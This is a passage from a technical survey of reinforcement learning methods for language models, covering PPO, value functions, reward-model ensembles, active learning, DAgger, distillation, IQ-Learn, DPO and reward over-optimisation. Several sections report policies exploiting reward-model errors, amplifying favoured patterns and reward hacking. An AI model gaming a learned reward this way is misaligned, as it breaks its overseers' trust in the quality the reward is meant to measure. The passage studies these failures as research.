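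Treating a whole response as one action is convenient when responses are short and the data are fresh, but old data become more of a problem as responses get longer. If the current policy makes every token 1% more likely than the old one did, a 48-token summary has a weight (the ratio of its new probability to its old one) of about 1.6, while a 1,000-token chain of reasoning has a weight of about 21,000. The ratio for each separate token is only 1.01, well inside PPO's limits.

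### Credit when a model takes many actions

A model that fixes software may read files, run tests and edit code for an hour before anyone finds out whether the fix works. The credit assignment problem is deciding which of those actions deserve credit for the result. Researchers working with simulators developed value functions partly to deal with this problem.

Suppose a value function estimates the chance of success at 0.5 when the task begins. The model finds the bug, which raises the estimate to 0.8, then deletes a file it needed, which lowers it to 0.1. The fix fails, so the reward is 0. If the whole run counts as one action with a baseline of 0.5, every step gets an advantage of −0.5, including finding the bug. Scoring each step with the value function instead gives +0.3 to finding the bug, −0.7 to deleting the file and −0.1 to the rest. The total is still −0.5, but deleting the file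 now gets most of the penalty.

Tool use also weakens both of Ahmadian and colleagues' arguments. Their environment appended only the model's own tokens, whereas a website or a test run returns results the model didn't choose, so chance affects the outcome again. A long run also gives the model many more chances to do something unusual. Clipping becomes more useful too, because a team has to train on older data unless it leaves hardware idle while waiting for the slowest run before each update.

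But a value function helps only if it predicts well from half-finished work, and it may have to learn to do so from a small number of passes and failures. Comparing whole runs requires no such predictions. If finding the bug helps, it will appear more often in successful runs than in failed ones and will get the right credit on average, although that may take many runs and a lot of compute. A third option is to go back to a point in the middle, try several continuations and count how many succeed. This is easy in a game that can be saved and in plain text, where the text so far is the entire state, but it may be impossible on a live website.

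None of these four teams' language-model experiments involved long tasks with tools, so the case for bringing value functions back has so far rested mostly on reasoning. The best-known counterexample is Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI designed for tool use and trained without a value function. This suggests that a value function isn't necessary, though a model trained with one might have learned more from the same number of runs.

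### Which parts carried over

The policy gradient carried over completely, since every reinforcement learning algorithm in this comparison uses it. The hardest test of whether a method carried over is whether it beats the alternatives with the same resources. PPO as a whole probably fails that test for short responses with one reward at the end. RLOO is simpler, needs less memory and did better in the only direct comparison, though the PPO in that comparison may have been poorly tuned.

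Clipping is worth keeping when a team reuses data or trains on responses from an older policy. The case for a value function is weak for short responses and stronger for long tasks where luck affects the outcome or where there is real information about the model's progress along the way. Neither kind of text training can do without a competent starting policy for long, but how competent it has to be depends on the reward. For fuzzy goals, the KL penalty, which didn't come from the Atari work, did more than either of PPO's additions to keep training on track.

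So PPO was less general than it would have to be for the argument for transfer to hold. Its design reflects a random starting policy and heavy reuse of each batch, as well as the form of the problem. Researchers could have discovered this in simulation. Schulman and colleagues started their robots from small random networks, but somebody could have repeated the clipping experiment with a pretrained robot policy and only two updates per batch. If clipping had stopped mattering there too, researchers would have had a reason to try REINFORCE on language models years earlier.

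## Whether a reward model knows when it is wrong

Every reward model has the weakness that it returns a score even for behaviour unlike anything people have judged. A score of 1.9 looks the same whether it is based on hundreds of similar comparisons or on none. One technique from the 2017 Atari and robot experiments addresses this weakness, and researchers later tested it unusually directly on a language model.

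An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. The models should make similar predictions where people's answers are enough to determine the reward, and may differ elsewhere. Researchers therefore use disagreement between the models as a measure of uncertainty.

Disagreement among reward models is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, and not aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. Suppose three reward models put the chance that people will prefer A to B at 10%, 50% and 90%. The average is 50%, and more human answers would show which model is closest. If all three had predicted an even split, the average would be the same, but their predictions would not differ, and more answers would change them little.

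An ensemble has two main uses. A team can save people's time by asking them only about the comparisons on which the members disagree most, which is a form of active learning. The team can also make the policy cautious by lowering the reward when the members disagree, so that the policy gains little from a response that only one member scores highly.

### Choosing what to ask in Atari

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they planned to show, had each model predict which clip a person would choose, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

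Christiano's team also ran the same training with randomly chosen pairs, using artificial labels in both cases. They write that in some tasks choosing pairs by disagreement "actually impairs performance". Other researchers later counted an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks. Christiano's team called the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer was worth. The models' predictions can differ on two clips even when the situation shown hardly matters to the agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Ibarz and colleagues chose pairs at random when they continued the Atari work a year later.

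### The same idea on summaries

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried this on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They wanted to use fewer labels because 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take one person about four years of full-time work.

The ensemble members started as copies of a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, differing only in their randomly initialized final layers. Fine-tuning then updated the whole network, so the other layers could become different too. Each member also saw different data, because a coin flip decided whether a comparison counted double or not at all for that member.

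The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons with hidden labels and revealed the label of one, until it had 4,096. Gleave and Irving compared four ways of choosing:

- at random
- the comparison on which the prediction was closest to 50%
- the comparison with the highest variance between members, much as in Atari
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly picked member, a method called Thompson sampling

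None of the other three significantly beat random choice. The second may have failed because people's answers were often noisy. A prediction near 50% can mean that people disagree about which summary is better, in which case asking one more person doesn't help much. The two methods that used the ensemble should have avoided this problem, but they did no better.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human comparisons and used it as an artificial labeler. They then knew the exact probability of each answer, so they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were furthest off. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

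The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so when it predicted a choice with 70% confidence, it was right about 70% of the time. But disagreement among its models was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that different random seeds were enough to produce a diverse set of reward models for simulated control tasks. Fine-tuning works with little data because the network stays close to what it learned in pretraining, which also keeps the members close to each other. If this is right, pretraining improves reward models but makes their disagreement less useful.

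The experiment covered only one task, and the program had to choose from existing pairs of summaries, though new pairs might have been more informative. There was also little room for any method to stand out, because even after training on the full set of comparisons, a model of this size agreed with the labelers only about 62% of the time.

### When every member likes a bad answer

Similar ensemble members are also a problem for a cautious policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to combine several scores into one reward: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies them to invented scores from three reward models.

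| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 4.1, −0.2, −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.90 |
| Bad, and all three overrate it | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.90 |

The mean alone ranks both bad responses above the good one. The two cautious rules reject the response that one model scores too high, but they still put the response that all three models score too high at the top. Its scores are so close that the variance penalty is less than 0.01. No way of combining these scores can fix this, because nothing in them indicates an error.

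### Different seeds and different pretraining

Coste and colleagues tested how much caution helps when the members do share a pretrained model. The five reward models in their ensemble differed in the random weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for people by labelling the training comparisons and judging the final responses. In some runs the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate how often people disagree.

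The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n as high as 12,500, choosing responses with a single reward model led to over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, and the final quality was about 30% higher than with a single model, or 75% higher with the flipped labels. The plain mean led to over-optimisation only with the flipped labels.

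With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it completely also took a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. So ensemble members built from one pretrained model can differ enough to be useful. Five noisy scores can be more reliable together than one, even if their disagreement is a poor guide to where to collect data, so this finding is consistent with Gleave and Irving's result.

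In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the shared-pretraining explanation more directly. They pretrained T5, a language model, five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, which produced 25 reward models for each combination of task and size.

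On ordinary test comparisons, these reward models were almost equally accurate. But when one of them picked a response as the best of many, reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it, while those from other runs gave it much lower scores. When two reward models from different runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that shared pretraining leads to shared errors.

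The choice of reward models also affected the quality of the selected responses. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from different runs raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons judged the responses, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons gave broadly similar results but detected more reward hacking.

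The ensembles missed some errors entirely, even when their members had been pretrained differently. Eisenstein and colleagues found five patterns in the outputs that reinforcement learning amplified because every member rewarded them. About 8% of the assistant replies that people had judged were in list form, but after training about half of the model's replies were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the post, much as GPT-2's summaries had in 2019. Models trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

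Some of these errors probably came from the human comparisons, which were used to train every member of the ensemble. People slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more, and training exaggerated both tendencies. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

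Gleave and Irving were right that shared pretraining makes reward models too similar, but shared pretraining is only part of the problem. Eisenstein's team didn't use their reward models to choose which comparisons to label, so they didn't show that separate pretraining would have made active learning work. Few teams could afford to test this with a large model, because they would have to pretrain it several times.

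### Cheaper measures of uncertainty

Many later papers have tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one pretrained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers, or heads, limited over-optimisation about as well as three complete models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which ensembles made from LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights spread through the network, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of simple heads.

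Another approach uses a single head and calculates its uncertainty as

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here z is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a response, and H records how the preferred and rejected responses in the training data differed. The uncertainty is large if z points in a direction that those comparisons hardly covered. This is closer to the measure Eisenstein and colleagues wanted, one that grows with distance from the training data. But it depends on the pretrained network's representation, so it can still miss a bad response that the network represents much like those in the training data.

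*RewardUQ* (2026) compared the single-head method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to get varied predictions. The single-head method scored best in most settings, but no method was best in all of them. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the pretrained network fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models were more overconfident. The paper didn't test whether any of these methods improves a policy.

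### Does the negative result still stand?

Several teams have since reported that active selection works for language models. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) agree in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* that earlier attempts were disappointing. Their method selects uncertain comparisons and also varies the prompts, to avoid collecting labels for many similar questions. It needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences.

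Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, found that how uncertainty is used also matters. For each prompt, their program generated 100 responses and picked two to compare. Choosing the pair that the reward models disagreed about most worked less well than double Thompson sampling, which picks the response that one randomly drawn reward model scores highest and then the response that another scores highest. Both responses then have some chance of being the best, so the program uses fewer labels to find out which of two poor responses is worse.

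The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), who added 100 small ensemble members to one reward model with about 9 billion parameters. Each member includes a random network that training never changes, so the members start with different predictions, which remain different until the data correct them. This directly addresses the lack of diversity that Gleave and Irving blamed.

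For each prompt, the program generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs, and requests a label for the pair on which the members disagree most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The members disagreed most on "positive" and "Neutral." and least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would be wasted.

This method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The gain came partly from choosing better pairs to label and partly from updating the policy and reward model continuously as labels arrived, which helped a lot even when the program chose pairs at random. The team's claim of a thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation.

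*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave almost no improvement over random choice and made each round of training take about 20 times as long. It seemed to protect one small model from occasional collapses in its general abilities. However, the team tested only one selection method, which was based on *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) and used no ensemble. It chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in reward. A large gap means that the model is already confident about which response is better, so this is nearly the reverse of choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagrees. The extra computing time would also matter less if people supplied the labels instead of an automatic judge, since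 people's time costs far more.

Gleave and Irving's result still holds for the setup they tested, in which a simple ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model chose among existing pairs. It no longer supports the broader claim that active selection can't help language models. The Atari method did not carry over unchanged, but versions with more diverse ensemble members, more varied prompts or better-chosen responses probably do.

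The main doubt is whether the gain would hold with real people. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues both simulated human choices with a reward model, which doesn't get tired or confused as people do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the most informative questions can be hard for a person to answer. That difficulty could cancel part of the gain. Researchers also still test some new methods in simulation first. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) call uncertainty in large reward models "a key challenge" and test their solution on simulated control tasks, where the simple ensemble had also looked promising.

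## Imitation, inverse reinforcement learning and direct preference training

A reward model can give wrong scores with high confidence, and an ensemble doesn't always reveal the error. Other methods for fuzzy goals do without a separate reward model. They copy an expert, infer from demonstrations what the expert was trying to achieve, or train the policy directly on people's comparisons. Researchers have tried all three approaches on both simulated agents and language models, and one was later adapted from language models to robots.

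### Why a cloned policy drifts

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the situations a demonstrator encountered. Once the policy acts by itself, its own actions determine which situations come next. Suppose a demonstrator in a kart race always stays near the middle of the track. A cloned policy that steers slightly wrong ends up near the edge, where it has no examples to follow. This makes another mistake more likely, a problem called compounding error.

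Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad it can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in a situation the expert would reach, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Compared with the expert, the cloned policy's extra cost is at most

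εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can then lead to mistakes at all the steps after it. If the first mistake made every remaining step bad, the average number of bad steps would be about 4.9, roughly half the bound. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average would be 0.1.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

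1. The expert does the task, and the policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The policy does the task, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The new examples join the old ones, and the policy trains on all of them.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the team keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

The bound is now uεT plus a constant that shrinks with more rounds, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the only cost is disagreeing with the expert, u is at most 1, and the main term in the example falls from 10 to 0.1.

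If one mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. Also, DAgger's ε is measured on the situations the policy itself gets into. These include awkward ones that the expert would avoid, so the same network may have a higher error rate there than in the expert's own situations.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game where the track floats in space and karts can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. Cloning got no better with more data, because the demonstration laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's controllers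 also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then labeled those situations.

Their third test was more like writing text. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time and used its guess for each letter to help with the next. A version that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for one trained with correct previous letters and 85.5% for one trained with DAgger. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, which limited how much errors could compound. By contrast, most of a language model's input may be its own writing by the end of a long response.

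### From a human expert to a teacher model

A language model trained by imitation learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Language researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Sun uses it to explain why RLHF can beat imitation. Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, while RLHF trains the model on responses it wrote itself. This difference and InstructGPT's extra labels probably both contribute to its advantage over imitation.

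DAgger is impractical when people write the labels. At every position in a bad summary, someone would have to read the text so far and supply the next token. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) avoids this problem in a system that searches for documents in several steps, where a wrong passage stays in the query for all later steps. The training data list the correct passages for each question, so a program can label every situation without human help.

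For open-ended text, a stronger language model can replace the expert. Training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher) is called distillation. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treats it as imitation learning with an expert that is always available. The student writes a response, the teacher gives probabilities for every next token in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Unlike DAgger, which keeps all its old examples, this method uses new responses that the student writes as it improves.

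The team used T5 students with 77, 250 and 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. Averaged over the three sizes, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods on news summaries, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic word problems. One of the usual methods also used the teacher's probabilities, but on a fixed set of texts, which suggests that much of the gain came from training on text the student generated. On summaries, on-policy distillation with 5% of the articles and no human-written summaries beat this fixed-text method with the full dataset.

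However, these tests don't involve fuzzy goals. The team scored summaries with ROUGE and translations with a similar word-matching measure, and arithmetic has right answers. Researchers also disagree about whether exposure bias does much harm in text. Agarwal and colleagues cite one paper that argues it doesn't and several that found it led to worse writing.

Small students raise a further problem, because they may be unable to match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the student can only spread its probability evenly or put 0.96 on the first token and 0.02 on each of the others. KL divergence gives a different answer depending on the direction of the comparison:

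| Student | Forward KL (average over the teacher's choices) | Reverse KL (average over the student's choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrates on one token | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the even student, which chooses the bad middle token a third of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the student that has learned one good option well and almost never uses the other. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best measure depended on the task. Reverse KL worked much better for training a model to follow varied instructions, but it made the writing less diverse.

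### What distillation costs and who uses it

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from 2025, credits DAgger as an inspiration. Its method rewards each token the student writes with

log p_teacher − log p_student

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is about −2.3. A one-line change implements this in code for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, by replacing the reference model with the teacher. The policy is then trained only to stay close to the teacher.

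The post gives an example in which a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as ordinary arithmetic, although the ice would have melted. The teacher's probabilities penalise the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which follows naturally from what came before. A single reward at the end would have marked the answer wrong without showing where the reasoning failed.

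Alibaba used this kind of training for the smaller Qwen3 models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning, with both starting from a model already trained to imitate the teachers' answers.

| Further training | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

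The last figure leaves out the cost of training the teacher, so distillation is this cheap only for a company that already has a stronger model. Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result, raising an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on the same test with about 77,000 prompts, though ten points on AIME are only three problems. The lab estimates that more supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers would have cost 9 to 30 times as much, but that estimate extrapolates a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

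Distillation first spread as a way to improve small models, including Alibaba's small vision-language models (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). By 2026, developers were also using it to combine several specialist models into one. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. A single student then learned from all of them by minimising reverse KL on its own responses.

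*Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar process with seven specialists. The student writes one response to each prompt, and the specialist for that subject supplies the probability of each token. At this stage, the developers switched off the automatic grading and did not penalize the student for diverging from a reference model. A student can forget skills that none of its teachers cover. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as an additional teacher.

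DAgger's central idea, getting expert labels for the learner's own mistakes, therefore carried over from racing games to commercial language models. The evidence that DAgger influenced this later work is unusually good, since both Agarwal's team and Thinking Machines Lab acknowledge it. But the labels now come from a teacher model instead of people. Whatever the student learns about fuzzy goals in this stage comes from feedback that people gave during the teacher's training, and any bad behavior the teacher learned then will probably pass to the student.

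The choice of teacher can also make the method fail. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn from copies of themselves that had been shown the solution to each problem. Models that write long chains of reasoning got worse with this training. Across five models and three mathematics tests, accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 50%.

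A likely explanation is that someone who has seen the answer writes differently from someone who has to find it, and the student can't imitate steps that depend on information it doesn't have. The planning program that taught the Mario controllers could also see information they couldn't, the game's internal state, but it was still a suitable expert because the controllers could learn from the screen when to jump. The student can't get the solution just by looking at the problem.

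### IQ-Learn

DAgger and distillation need an expert who can answer questions during training. When researchers have only recordings of the expert, they can try inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal and then trains a policy on that reward. In the usual approach, an inner loop trains a policy to maximise the current guess at the reward, and an outer loop compares that policy with the expert and revises the guess. Training is often unstable because the policy and the reward are each learned from the other while both keep changing.

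Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced the two parts with one function. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward to come after taking action a in state s, including a bonus for keeping actions varied. Everything else follows from Q:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the possible actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(next state)

V is the value of being in a state, π is the policy and r is the implied reward. If chance affects the next state, r uses the average of V over the possible next states. If a state has two actions with Q-values of 2.0 and 0.6, V is about 2.22 and the policy takes the first action 80% of the time. If that action leads to a state with V = 1.5 and γ is 1, its implied reward is 0.5.

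This resembles behavioural cloning more than it first appears to. One version of the method includes a penalty on the square of the implied reward. On a fixed set of demonstrations, with simple dynamics like those of text, its objective works out as the average over the expert's actions of

log π(a | s) − α · r(s, a)²

The first term is behavioural cloning. It depends only on the gaps between Q-values, so adding 5 to the Q-values of both actions in the example would not change it. The second term links the level of Q in one state to the value of the next state, so the policy also learns from where each action led.

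Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn reached expert performance on Atari games and scored three to seven times higher than earlier imitation methods, with a third as many game steps. In some simpler tasks, a single demonstration was enough. IQ-Learn adds fewer than 15 lines of code to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The obsidian team, which came second in the 2021 Minecraft contest with IQ-Learn, used an online version that learns from the agent's own play as well as from the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues describe several adjustments the team made by hand. The team removed all the moments when the demonstrators did nothing, and it let the agent end an episode only when it was confident enough, because otherwise the agent tended to stop too early. The policy's memory also mattered, because with it the agent learned to swim, which requires repeating one action over many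 steps. So the contest result doesn't show how much of obsidian's success came from the learning algorithm.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for text

Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon, who had both worked on IQ-Learn, applied its approach to language models in *SequenceMatch* (2023). Ordinary training on text doesn't teach a model how to continue after it has written something no person would have written. *SequenceMatch* instead compares whole sequences generated by the model with sequences from the data, which penalizes the model for strange outputs.

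It also adds a backspace action, which lets the model delete a bad token and return to text like what it was trained on. This lowers u, the term in the DAgger bound for how much damage a single mistake can do. The paper reports improvements over ordinary maximum-likelihood training on text generation and arithmetic. The method needs no adversarial training or architectural changes, but the model has to generate text during training, which takes longer than reading a fixed dataset.

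Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues returned to the idea in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also builds on IQ-Learn. They treat it as next-token prediction with an additional term, much like the objective above, and it can run on fixed data without generating anything. The added term should require little extra computation, because V comes from numbers the language model already computes. They emphasise that the model's responses stay more varied while it still does well on the task.

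Practitioners don't appear to have adopted either method widely. The training processes described for Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Motif 3 use ordinary supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. One probable reason is that imitation is now usually only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation then train the model on its own output, which can fix some of the same problems and leave less for a better imitation method to improve. The Minecraft obsidian task, by contrast, had no later training stage and no teacher model.

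IQ-Learn improved on a simple starting point in a simulated environment and, on the evidence so far, with a language model too. But it has not clearly beaten the alternatives for the same money, and it hasn't become the method people use.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also gets a reward out of the policy, but it learns from comparisons. The derivation starts with the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, which gives a response y to a given prompt the probability

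p(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rearranging gives

r(y) = b · log(p(y) / p_ref(y)) + b · log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels:

r_A − r_B = b · [log(p(A) / p_ref(A)) − log(p(B) / p_ref(B))]

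Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers A in terms of only the policy and the reference model. Training then raises the probability of the choices people made, as it would for a reward model, but the network being trained is the policy itself.

Suppose b is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The bracket is then log 4, or about 1.39, the implied difference in reward is 0.139, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is only 53%. For a prediction of 82%, the bracket would have to reach 15, which means A's probability relative to B's would have to grow by a factor of about 3 million. For two 48-token summaries, this requires only that each token of A become about 17% more likely and each token of B about 15% less likely.

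DPO became popular because it needs no reward model, no value function and no responses generated during training. Meta used it for its Llama 3 models in 2024. DPO has done better than PPO in some tests and worse in others.

Basic DPO, however, learns only from responses collected beforehand, so if the policy drifts towards a new kind of bad response, nothing in the data will correct it. The formula also depends only on how probable A is relative to B. If A's probability falls by half and B's falls to a tenth, A has become more probable relative to B, as intended, but the lost probability has gone to other responses that people may never have judged.

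DPO was first tested on text, so it didn't carry over from games in the usual sense. But its mathematics is close to IQ-Learn's, since both recover a reward from the policy instead of training a separate reward network. Stefano Ermon co-wrote both papers as well as *SequenceMatch*, so experience from simulated control may have helped develop DPO even if the method was new.

### Do people judge rewards or choices?

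In DPO, the normalizing term Z cancels because the two responses share a prompt. It wouldn't cancel for most pairs of game clips, because they usually begin in different situations. To adapt DPO's method to clips, researchers have had to ask what people are judging when they say one clip is better.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the rewards in each clip. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed instead that people consider each clip's regret, the total amount by which its choices fell short of the best ones available.

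The two readings can give different results even for a two-step clip. In this invented example, the game ends after the second step and has no discounting.

| | Best possible total from the start | Rewards collected | Total reward | Shortfall at each step | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 10 | 4, then 4 | 8 | 1, then 1 | 2 |
| Clip B | 3 | 1, then 2 | 3 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

The player in A started with a lot of reward available and missed some of it, while the player in B started with little available and played perfectly. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose A about 99% of the time if they judge total reward, but 12% of the time if they judge regret.

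In general, when chance plays no part,

regret = best total from the start − rewards collected − best total still available at the end

The readings therefore differ when clips start from different situations or stop before the task is over. A two-second clip of a boat turning towards the finish line may contain no reward, but its regret is low because the boat is now well placed.

Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people watching a vehicle make deliveries on a small grid. The regret model predicted those choices better than the older assumption that people judge total reward, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), examines why the older assumption had still worked well. If people judge regret, a model that assumes they judge total reward learns roughly how good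 each action is compared with the best one. Using that as a reward is a mistake in principle, but it often still leads the agent to good actions.

Joey Hejna and colleagues, including Knox, turned the regret reading into a training method in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023). If the best policy keeps its actions varied, as in IQ-Learn, the shortfall of an action is proportional to minus the log of its probability under that policy. The predicted preference between two clips is then

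P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · [Σ log π(actions in A) − Σ log π(actions in B)]))

where α is a constant, and later steps can count for less. This has no reward and no Z, so the clips can start anywhere. Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other, without any reinforcement learning.

The team tested the method on simulated robot arms doing tasks such as opening drawers. It generally did as well as or better than learning a reward first and then using reinforcement learning on the recorded data, and it needed less computation. In the main experiments, however, the preferences came from an artificial judge that judged by regret, as the method assumes people do. These experiments show that the method works if people judge by regret, but they don't test whether people do, which Knox's experiments address.

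The question hardly matters for ordinary chat responses. If a whole response counts as one action, its regret is the best reward available for that prompt minus the reward it earned. The best reward is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the comparison, just as Z does. In the example, if both players had started with 10 available, their regrets would have been 2 and 7, and A would be preferred 99% of the time under both readings. If a KL penalty also replaces the bonus for varied actions, Contrastive Preference Learning becomes DPO.

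This difficulty is real in games but disappears in simple fine-tuning, where methods that ignore it lose nothing. The difficulty returns if people compare unfinished attempts by a model that uses tools, or attempts that began in different places. Luck can also make the readings differ. A model may make a sensible request to a website that happens to be down, which lowers the reward it collects without making its choice any worse. There is little evidence yet about how people judge such cases, and the best comes from a delivery game on a grid.

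## Over-optimising a learned reward

RLHF and direct preference training both optimise a policy towards a learned approximation of human judgments. Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the learned reward after true quality has started to fall. Researchers saw it in Atari before they saw it with reward models for language, so it is a good test of whether they can use failures in simulators to anticipate failures in foundation models.

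### How a policy finds the errors

A reward model can be accurate on average and still cause this failure. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any good one. Such responses will barely affect the model's measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Best-of-n sampling will pick one about 1% of the time when n is 10, but 63% when n is 1,000. Reinforcement learning can produce them even more often, because once the policy has generated one, training makes it more common.

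Not every error in the reward model makes quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where the score is true quality plus independent random error. If both follow a bell curve and are measured from their averages, then

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

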